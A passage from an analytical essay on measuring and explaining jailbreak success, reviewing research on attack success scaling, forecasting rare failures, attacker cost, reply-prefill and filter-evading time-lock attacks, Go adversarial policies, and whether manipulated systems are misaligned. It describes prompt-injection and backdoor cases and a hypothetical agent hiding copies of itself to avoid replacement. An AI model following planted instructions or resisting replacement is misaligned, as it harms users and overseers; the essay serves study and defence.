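$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N},$$

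where $C$, $\nu$ and $\mu$ are constants. If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, $\mu$ is zero and the power law returns. If even the hardest request keeps some minimum chance of success, $\mu$ is above zero and the exponential soon dominates. With a minimum chance of 1%, for example, practically nothing survives 1,000 attempts.

In their experiments, the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct followed the power law without an attack and departed from it once they added text optimised to break the model. A much stronger GPT model stayed close to the power law even under attack. Two models are weak evidence for a general rule about model strength. Mathematically, though, an extrapolation that assumes a power law will understate the danger whenever the attack is strong enough to give every request a minimum chance of succeeding.

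### Forecasting the worst query in a deployment

ASR@N concerns many attempts at the same goal. A developer may also want to know whether any of the millions of different messages her system receives will trigger a rare behaviour. Tests on a sample of typical inputs miss failures too rare to appear in it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get more information from such a sample.

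Each query has an *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's reply to it shows the behaviour being tested for. A query that produced a refusal may have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in 50, and one reply is not enough to tell which. Measuring this probability separates near misses from safe queries, even when no query in the test has caused a failure.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. It is roughly the level that the most dangerous query will reach in a deployment of $n$ queries. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, describes the largest values in a big sample. On the assumption that the elicitation probabilities, suitably transformed, belong to the most common of its three types, the theory gives a power law:

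$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}.$$

Jones and colleagues estimate the constants $c$ and $k$ from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the line.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and the single worst has one in 10,000. As powers of ten these are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplied the exponent by two thirds. If that pattern holds, two more tenfold increases take the exponent to $-2.67$ and then to $-1.78$. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore be expected to succeed about once in 60 tries. A developer who looked only at the replies to the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have seen no failures.

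### How the forecasts fared

The main experiment concerned dangerous information about ten chemicals and nine biological substances. A Claude model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast what would happen in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities.

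| Quantity to forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one reply to each query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The range in the second row covers different test sizes, and the third row comes from tests of 1,000 queries.

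Forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues report 86% when 900 queries were used to predict 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The extreme-value method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, while the bell curve underestimated it 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

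Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to get from the model's internal calculations. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real use by sampling many replies to each query and searching them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

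Jones and colleagues also applied the method to inputs that nobody had chosen to cause a failure. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions of the kind a company gives a model when it builds a sales or medical assistant, then asked the model multiple-choice questions. Some answers amounted to seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error in predicting the highest probability of such an answer was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. On questions where no set of instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. Carlsmith's practical PS-alignment requires a similar forecast, of whether power-seeking will appear on any input the system receives. But a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may be a poor guide to what it would do with real options.

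The forecasts all assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries and that only their number grows. The simulated attackers did not adapt, and the largest deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, but they acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust to the model. Their forecasts can account for many more queries of known kinds, but not for kinds that nobody has invented yet.

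They are also wary of the obvious alternative, deliberately searching for the worst input. A search can find failures so rare that they would never come up in practice, and it can miss others by looking in the wrong place. The first objection is a good one when all the inputs come from typical users, but it is much weaker once attackers are present, because they also search for failures and will reuse the ones they find.

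### Computation as a price

Counting attempts treats them all as requiring equal effort. An attack that fills in a ready-made template takes almost no effort per attempt, while one that uses the model's internal workings to search for a string of characters may run the model more than 100 times for each step. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) adapts a measure from cryptography, where the strength of encryption is the amount of computation needed to break it. The paper counts the arithmetic operations an attack uses and plots the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the running total. Its main measure is the amount of computation at which an attack first succeeds on half of the requests.

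The tests covered ten small open models and 200 harmful requests, with at most ten steps per attack. The results below are for two sizes of Qwen2.5, with compute given in trillions of operations per request.

| Attack | Cost to reach 50%, 0.5 billion parameters | ASR within ten steps | Cost to reach 50%, 7 billion parameters | ASR within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search using the model's internals | 20.0 | 99% | 399.7 | 73% |
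| A second model rewrites the request | 15.5 | 99% | 38.9 | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 99% | 22.8 | 94% |

The search took 20 times as much effort against the larger model, while templates took less than three times as much. A sensible attacker would therefore use templates, so the larger size offers little protection against him. Safety training had a similarly uneven effect on another model, Qwen3-4B. It raised the effort needed for templates only slightly, from 21.2 to 24.5. The search never reached 50% success against the original model, but did against the safety-trained one. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training had used natural-language attacks, which the search does not produce.

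An attacker can also find an adversarial string using a small model they control, then send it to a larger model. In one test, this attack succeeded on 15% of requests. More computation did not raise the success rate, which was limited by how well the strings transferred to the larger model.

All three attacks take little compute. The search took three to ten hours on one graphics card to attack 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request, and the other two methods took an hour or less. These times include running an automatic judge, which an attacker could replace by reading the reply. Because the times are so short, they are more useful for comparing attacks than for deciding whether anyone would be deterred. They also omit the time a person spends devising a new attack, which is the largest part of the effort against a well-defended model.

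### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures that time directly. Its specialists record how long they take to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general way around a model's safety rules that works on many requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of this testing. According to the government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time increased roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

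In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, team leader Xander Davies (2025) said that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, but those for other harmful content took ten minutes, which suggests that companies have concentrated on the harms they fear most. Davies attributes the gains to the work companies put into safeguards. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and differences in capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

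Hours of expert work reflect the effort a serious attacker would need more closely than any count of attempts. But they are hard to compare because they depend on who the experts are. A team that broke the previous model last month starts with ideas that a newcomer lacks. The hours also cover only the first discovery of a jailbreak. Once somebody has posted a universal jailbreak on a forum, the next person can copy it in a minute.

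The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating for jailbreaks that scores these kinds of effort separately. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three. Two cover the likelihood of an attack, based on how easy the jailbreak is to discover and how easy it is to use afterwards. The other two cover severity, based on how much the attacker gains beyond what other tools offer and how many kinds of attack the jailbreak opens up. The gain matters most, and a jailbreak that offers nothing new scores zero for it. The draft concerns cyber-attacks. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft until it has considered them.

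### Where recent models stand

AISI's searches still succeed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that Davies's team had recently got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The hardest cases Davies described in December took about as long, so this is not evidence of another 40-fold increase in the time required.

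The most direct comparison of 2026 models measures the attacker's effort in dollars. The research organisation FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four models under identical conditions into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and estimated what it would cost to do so reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for an estimated cost of less than $300.

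An attacker who can choose among the four models would pick one of the two that took little effort to jailbreak, unless he needs something only the models that resisted can do. Their resistance was measured only against the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the agents that completed many harmful tasks when Kothamasu and colleagues split the tasks into parts.

Comparable figures for prompt injection are harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute and the security company Grey Swan ran an exercise in which people attacked AI agents, and it identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. This shows that agents fail often when many people attack them, but without the number of attempts, we can't calculate a success rate or tell whether a newer agent is any better. An agent's developer would need the equivalent of ASR@N for planted text, with $N$ set by how many messages a stranger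 can get the agent to read. For an agent that reads email, $N$ could be very large.

### Judges that make mistakes

Nobody can read millions of replies, so all the large studies use a language model or a trained classifier to decide which attempts succeeded. The choice of judge changes the result. When Feng and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B with random changes, ASR@1000 was 98% with one judge and 88% with the other.

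Repeated sampling magnifies the effect of a judge's false positives, because ASR@N counts a request as broken if the judge flags any of the $N$ replies. If a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 and these errors are independent, the measured ASR@100 will be about 10% and ASR@1000 about 63%. Some of the steep rise in published curves may therefore come from judge errors. Checking by hand the requests that the judge flagged only once in hundreds of attempts would show how much.

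Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, ran their judge nine times on every reply and took the majority verdict. This reduces errors that vary between runs, but it doesn't help when the judge misclassifies a reply every time, as it may do with a convincing but useless set of instructions.

### What the attacker may touch

The same study shows that attack success depends heavily on the threat model. It tested 32 open models with 56 known jailbreaks, then also let the attacker write the opening of the model's reply, which some companies allow programmers to do. This raised the attack success rate 3.4-fold on average across the models, and from 0.6% to 96.5% for Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct. Similar text placed at the end of the user's message raised the rate by only 3 to 5 percentage points, so the placement of the text mattered far more than its wording.

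A developer who measured 0.6% and later switched on that feature would have a system about which her test said almost nothing.

A search that finds nothing has a similar limit. If a fixed attack fails 300 times in a row on one request, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 1%, since an attack with a chance of 1% or more would fail 300 times in a row less than 5% of the time. That bound covers only this attack on this request. Ehghaghi and colleagues, whose own attacks did not adapt to the target, cite a 2025 study in which attacks designed around the target's defences broke 12 defences more than 90% of the time, although the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The earlier tests accurately measured how the defences withstood attackers who hadn't studied them.

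## Whether an eliciting input must exist

A search that fails leaves open whether there was anything to find. FAR.AI may have failed to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 because no jailbreak exists, or because its testers stopped too early. Some researchers have looked for a proof instead, asking whether every system of a certain kind must have an input that makes it misbehave. It is easy to read too much into their theorems, because an attack on a deployed system depends on three separate claims:

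- Existence: some input makes the system misbehave.
- Findability: somebody can find such an input with the time, money and access they have.
- Use: somebody sends it to the system.

Existence alone can defeat full alignment, but practical alignment fails only if the input arrives.

An input that elicits misbehavior can exist even when an outsider has almost no chance of finding it. Suppose an employee secretly trains a model to misbehave only when it receives a password of 128 random bits. A stranger who tried a billion passwords a second would need around $10^{22}$ years to try them all. The employee already knows the password, so whether the model ever misbehaves depends on whether he, or someone he tells, wants it to.

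### A theorem about longer prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved an existence result for language models. They score every sentence for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's score after a given prompt is the average score of the next sentence it would write.

They then treat the model as a mixture. Its training data came from many sources, some polite and some vicious, so we can think of the model as a blend of a well-behaved writer $P_+$ and a badly behaved writer $P_-$:

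$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the bad writer's share before anybody has typed anything, and safety training makes it small. A prompt changes the shares. If the bad writer would be much more likely than the good one to produce the text so far, that text is evidence that the bad writer is at work, and the model's continuation shifts accordingly. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the bad writer after a prompt $s$ are

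$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Suppose the prior odds are one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is $e$ times (about 2.7 times) as likely to come from the bad writer as from the good one.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds on the bad writer | Bad writer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.00015 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 0.022 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 1.2 | 55% |
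| 20 | 485 | 99.8% |

The model's behavior changes very little over the first ten sentences, then changes sharply within the next ten. Better safety training delays this only slightly. If it cut the prior odds a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the attacker would need seven more sentences to reach even odds, because the required length grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$.

The theorem has three conditions:

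- The bad writer's share $\alpha$ is above zero.
- The bad writer's average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever prompt came before.
- The two writers stay distinguishable. When the bad writer produces a text, each new sentence favours the bad writer over the good one by more than a factor of $e^{\beta}$ on average, however long the text already is. (More exactly, the average logarithm of the ratio is above $\beta$.)

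The proof is short in outline. If the bad writer produces texts of $n$ sentences, the average logarithm of $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$ is more than $\beta n$. At least one text must be as good as the average, so some prompt multiplies the odds by more than $e^{\beta n}$. For a large enough $n$ this overwhelms any positive $\alpha$, the bad writer takes over almost entirely, and by assumption the bad writer's next sentence is bad. Wolf and colleagues show that the model's score falls below $\gamma+\epsilon$ for some prompt of

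$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences. With $\alpha$ at one in a million, $\beta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, that is 20 sentences.

The same mathematics explains why ordinary users might never see the change. If a text comes from the good writer, the ratio $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$ averages at most 1, so the chance that it reaches a million is at most one in a million. An attacker can deliberately reach that ratio in 14 sentences. Real users don't write exactly like the good writer, so the one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration.

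### What the experiments found

Nobody can extract the two writers from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. The good writer was Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained open model, and the bad writer was a copy of it trained on statements displaying a bad trait. Their main example was disagreeableness, and they repeated the work with hostility to immigration.

For models in this family, they estimated that $\beta$ is between 5 and 20, far above the value of 1 in the table, and that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30. At those values a few sentences should be enough. When they fed the chat model text written by the bad copy, it lost its good behaviour after about three sentences, roughly the predicted length. Standing instructions to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

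They also estimated $\beta$ for the model before safety training and found it about five times smaller. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to tell apart from good behaviour, and so easier to elicit. Reaching even odds of bad behaviour takes 14 sentences of input when $\alpha$ is one in a million and $\beta=1$, but only five when $\alpha$ is one in a billion and $\beta=5$.

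These experiments show that the mechanism works on an open model from 2023 and on personality traits. They are weak evidence about how a current model would respond to a request for help with a weapon.

### Where real systems differ from the theorem

Real prompts have a maximum length, but the theorem still applies if the required prompt fits within it, as a 20-sentence prompt easily does. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in principle protect a well-aligned model. In the table, a ten-sentence limit would keep the bad writer's share to 2.2%, which may or may not be tolerable.

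The assumption that $\beta$ never shrinks matters more. Suppose the first sentence of a prompt multiplies the odds of the bad writer by $e$, and each later sentence adds half as much to the log odds as the one before. Then a prompt of any length multiplies the odds by less than $e^2$, or about 7.4, so prior odds of one in a million would never rise above 7.4 in a million. No prompt could bring out the bad writer, even though its share would be above zero.

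Safe text shifts the odds toward the good writer. A company's standing instructions are text the good writer would be likely to produce, so the attacker has to outweigh them. The extra length Wolf and colleagues need for their guarantee grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. The model's own replies also affect the odds. If an attacker writes three sentences a turn, the model refuses in four, and every sentence is equally strong evidence, the odds move against the attacker each turn. He can avoid this by putting everything into one long message or starting a new conversation.

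The theorem covers only the model, but many companies put a separate filter around it. The closest case Wolf and colleagues consider is a system that writes $n$ replies and sends the best one. This adds only $\log n$ to the bracket in the formula, so when $\beta=1$ the attacker needs about five more sentences if the system chooses among 100 replies. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that can reject all 100.

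The proof fails if the bad writer's share $\alpha$ is exactly zero, because $\log(1/\alpha)$ is then infinite. Language models ordinarily give every possible next token some probability, but this does not guarantee that $\alpha$ is above zero or that every model is vulnerable. A model could give a particular bad reply a probability of one in a billion after every possible prompt. No prompt would then make the reply likely, and the model could not be split into two writers that meet the theorem's conditions. Some systems do produce exact zeros by discarding the least likely tokens before choosing one, but this helps little against a prompt that has already made the bad reply likely.

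The theorem proves that models of a certain kind have inputs that elicit bad behavior, but experiments have to determine whether a given model is of that kind. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence the model writes. Someone who wants a long and accurate set of instructions needs the model to keep behaving badly for pages, and to know the subject while it does.

The proof builds its prompts by sampling from the bad writer, which an attacker cannot access directly. Wolf and colleagues trained a copy instead, which requires either the model's weights or a similar enough model. They also prove that if the evidence per sentence does not vary too much, most long enough samples will work, so the attacker does not need to find one exceptional text.

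### The geometry of image classifiers

Researchers have studied adversarial inputs much longer for images than for text, and one recent explanation of them is geometric. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) compares the set of natural photographs of cats with the set of all images that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence.

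They measured how many dimensions each set has, which is roughly the number of independent ways to vary a picture and stay inside the set. To sample the network's set, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was confident that it was looking at a cat. They then calculated

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is how much the samples vary in direction $j$. If they vary in only one direction, $d$ is 1, and if they vary equally in $k$ directions, $d$ is $k$.

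For the small pictures in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 dimensions, the set of natural pictures in a class had about 10 dimensions by this measure and about 20 by another. The set that a standard network confidently accepted as belonging to a class had about 3,060. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently accepts vastly more pictures as cats than a person would, and almost all of them look like noise. This is the "exponential misalignment" of the title. "Misalignment" here means a mismatch between the network's categories and ours, which a network can have without having bad objectives in Carlsmith's sense.

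A set with so many dimensions passes close to almost every picture. In a simplified model, each dimension that the set lacks adds an average of 1/6 to its squared distance from a random picture. The squared distance between two random pictures in 3,072 dimensions averages 512. The squared distance from a random picture to a set is about 500 if the set has only a few dimensions, but about 50 if it spans every dimension. An attacker therefore rarely needs to change a picture of a dog much to make the network call it a cat.

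If this explanation is right, networks that resist attack better should have smaller sets. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks. The sets of the most resistant networks had about 250 dimensions, at least ten times as many as natural pictures. The best of these networks still fail on more than a quarter of pictures under attack. When the researchers sampled from the few sets whose dimension was closest to that of natural pictures, some samples were recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

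The correlation supports the explanation but does not show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust, because nobody had trained these networks to reduce it. The two main measurements are also partly dependent on each other. If a tiny change to noise is enough for a network to classify it as a cat, the samples will be nearly the same as the original noise, which varies in every direction. A short distance therefore produces a high measured dimension more or less automatically.

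The pattern holds broadly across vision models. For larger pictures with 150,528 dimensions, an ordinary network's sets had more than 130,000 dimensions. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, gave similar results, and its set for a caption of random letters was as large as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore and colleagues suggest that their result extends to language, but they ran no experiments on text. They think it likely that exponentially many strings of gibberish would lead a language model to any given next word, and they cite earlier work that used such strings to get better marks from an AI grader. If they are right, many strings of gibberish would make a chatbot misbehave. But many jailbreaks are requests that a person would understand, and training a model to ignore gibberish would not remove those.

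### When no fast filter can spot the bad prompt

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, an input filter that runs much faster than the model cannot catch whatever bad inputs exist.

The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a way to seal a message with little work so that opening it takes a large, fixed amount of work. In one version, opening the message requires repeatedly squaring a number, and there is no known way to speed this up by using more computers. The sender has a shortcut because she knows a secret about the numbers involved.

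An attacker can seal a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and disguise the result as an innocent prompt. Writing a varied text involves many arbitrary choices, and the sealed message can determine them because it looks like random data. The model recovers the choices from the text, opens the puzzle and obeys the instruction. A filter without time to open the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

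The result assumes several things:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe.
- The filter is much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this on the grounds that anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could simply use the filter in place of the model.
- The filter does not have full access to the model's internal workings while in use.
- Innocent prompts are varied, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
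- The model is one that the proof specially constructs to look for hidden messages and obey them.

The last assumption limits the result most. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behaviour is contrived. They proved that models exist for which filtering fails, but not that it fails for any model now in use. For their constructed model, however, they showed both that bad prompts exist and that an attacker can produce them about as quickly as an ordinary person's prompts are produced.

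The relevance of the contrived example has been defended with a precedent from 2016, when thieves stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that had once seemed theoretical. The theft shows that some contrived flaws become real. A better reason to take the theorem seriously is that the model might come from somebody the user does not trust. A company that buys a model from an unknown supplier cannot rule out that the supplier built in a hidden puzzle, and the theorem shows that a light filter would not protect the company. A developer who trained her own model in the normal way has much less reason to worry about hidden puzzles, although her filter may fail for more ordinary reasons.

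Ball and colleagues extend the argument to filters that read the model's replies. Here a filter can fail even if it is more powerful than the model, but only where it is very hard to judge whether a reply is harmful. Their example is a business plan that subtly leads a firm to exclude certain customers. They accept that such a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. They conclude that no filter outside a model can make it safe, but their theorems support only the narrower conclusion that no such filter can be guaranteed to work for every model and every kind of harm.

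### A superhuman Go program and an opponent trained to beat it

In the board game Go, researchers looked for a bad input and found one. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. More search, measured in "visits" per move, makes it stronger, and around 64 visits makes it superhuman.

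KataGo was certain to have weaknesses, since no computer can work out perfect play in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether anyone could find them with reasonable effort. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training it could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see the network's weights. It trained against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with weak early versions, and learned only from its own moves.

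The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games it played.

They trained a new attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which makes it far stronger than any human. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

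The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of each game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Human amateurs beat the attacker because it had only learned to exploit a single weakness that they do not share.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and studied their games with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. They were trying to win by playing good Go, while the attacker was looking for moves that this particular program handled badly. Self-play missed the weakness too, because KataGo practised against an opponent with the same blind spot.

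The weakness was easy to exploit once it was known. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without any computer help, beat a leading KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the same idea against several other top programs.

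### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring of stones was forming. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker, and its May 2023 network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against that attacker, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website. The team then trained the attacker further against the repaired network, and the attacker started winning again with a slightly different ring.

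Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*) tested this repair again on later networks and also tested two other repairs. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, in case the old design was the cause. The table gives the attackers' results. The 65% for the December 2023 network comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work.

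| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair for rings | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Original ring attacker | 32 | 0% |
| The same | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | New attacker with a different trick | 512 | 91% |
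| KataGo, May 2024, trained on both tricks | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

Some attackers had more training than others, so the rows can't be used to rank the networks. For example, the December 2023 network was not necessarily weaker than the one from May.

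Every repair worked against the attacks it was built for but failed against an attacker trained afterwards. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all of the earlier attackers nearly every time. A new attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions still learned to beat it, using a different kind of ring and less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo. People see these rings as much the same and can easily learn to deal with them. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning what they have in common.

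Tests of the transformer showed that the old network design was not the cause. The transformer, which *Adversarial policies in Go* describes as "just shy of superhuman", even lost 2.5% of its games to the original ring attacker, which had never played against it before. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play.

The repairs did make attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won almost none when KataGo searched eight times as much, and further training did not help. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took much less computation than finding it. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. They therefore think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, but that there are too few ways to generate those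 attacks with little computation.

In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed these attacks among the known imperfections of programs trained in this way, but it did not test any newer version of KataGo.

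## Whether a manipulated system counts as misaligned

When KataGo lost to the ring attack, it was pursuing the right goal but misevaluated the board. By Carlsmith's definition, this is a failure of competence, not misalignment, even though an opponent had learned to cause the error.

Language models are harder to diagnose because their training has no single clear goal. It rewards them for predicting text, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When an attacker gets a chatbot to misbehave, whether it counts as misaligned under Carlsmith's definition depends on whether its objectives went wrong or only its beliefs. Here, a system's objectives are the outcomes its behaviour steers towards, and its beliefs are what it acts on as true.

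### Four test cases

If a user asks a chatbot to help him empty somebody else's bank account, and keeps rephrasing after it refuses until it helps, the chatbot has done what the user wanted but violated the developer's intentions. If his rewording disguised the request and the chatbot treated it as an ordinary banking question, the chatbot made a mistake. If it recognised the theft and helped anyway, because something in the wording led it to put following instructions above preventing harm, its priorities are not the ones the developer intended, and the behaviour is misaligned. One could object that a developer who knows people will jailbreak her chatbot accepts the result by releasing it. Carlsmith still counts a system's behaviour as unintended when its designers deploy it expecting it to seek power, though he admits that this is not a very principled choice.

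In the next case, a user asks an agent to summarise her inbox, and one email contains text telling it to forward her invoices to a stranger. The agent forwards them, against the intentions of both the user and the developer. Perhaps its objective is to do what its user asks, and it mistook the planted text for her request. Or perhaps it learned to follow any instruction it reads. If nearly all the instructions in its training came from users, both objectives would have produced the same behaviour in training, as finding the arrow and finding the exit did in Carlsmith's mazes. A developer could ask the agent who wrote the instruction. If it correctly names the stranger but still obeys, a false belief about who wrote the instruction does not explain the failure. The test is imperfect, because what a model reports about a text may not determine how it responds.

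A third user tells a chatbot that he is a hospital pharmacist and asks what dose of a medicine is dangerous. He is lying, but the chatbot answers as it should answer a pharmacist. The developer wanted it to help pharmacists, so its objective is the intended one and only its belief about him is false. Carlsmith accepts that a fully aligned system can fall for a deception. But in his own example, a stock-market system misjudges a share price, and he finds it odd that, given its false belief, we would rather it had been trying to lose money. He concludes that calling such behaviour aligned probably relies on a common-sense reading of the combination of objectives and abilities we have in mind.

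The pharmacist's story can also expose a problem with a chatbot's priorities. A chatbot that accepts any story, however much harm would follow if it were false, may be giving too little weight to that harm. The spies who manipulated Claude succeeded by falsely claiming to work for security firms, but outsiders cannot tell whether they exploited this fault or another.

Finally, suppose a company uses an agent to manage its computers, and the agent reads an input and starts hiding copies of itself so that the staff can't replace it. Neither the company nor the developer wanted this, and the agent's objective on that input is not the one they intended. The behaviour is misaligned even if an attacker wrote the input to cause it. Carlsmith's exemption for changes to a system's weights doesn't apply, because the input came through a channel the designers built. The behaviour would not be misaligned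 if the input had convinced the agent that criminals were impersonating the staff, because the agent would then be trying to protect the company. Its mistake would be the same kind as the chatbot's with the false pharmacist.

### Conflicting norms and shallow alignment

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Raphaël Millière (2025) argues that many successful attacks reveal a fault in alignment itself. Developers commonly train chatbots to follow norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but helpfulness and harmlessness conflict whenever help would do harm. An attacker can describe a situation in which refusing seems to have bad consequences, or in which the rule against harm seems not to apply. The chatbot then follows whichever trained tendency the wording activates most strongly.

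Millière contrasts this with how people settle conflicts between duties. Someone who has promised to meet a friend will break the promise to prevent a serious accident, because she sees that both duties apply and that one matters more. He thinks a model capable of real deliberation would have to notice such a conflict, judge how much each norm matters in the situation, and act on that judgment. He argues that current training does not produce this ability. He calls the result shallow alignment, because harmful abilities remain and are only harder to reach with ordinary prompts.

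The models may just be gullible and fail to see how absurd an attacker's story is. Millière replies that plausible stories work too. A pupil might ask a chatbot to help him rehearse a debate by defending a hateful position. If the chatbot writes hate speech, it has settled a real conflict badly even if the pupil's story is true, which distinguishes this case from that of the false pharmacist. Millière's reply is weaker for far-fetched stories. He points out that models can recognise an implausible story when asked to assess it, but this doesn't show that they did so when nobody asked.

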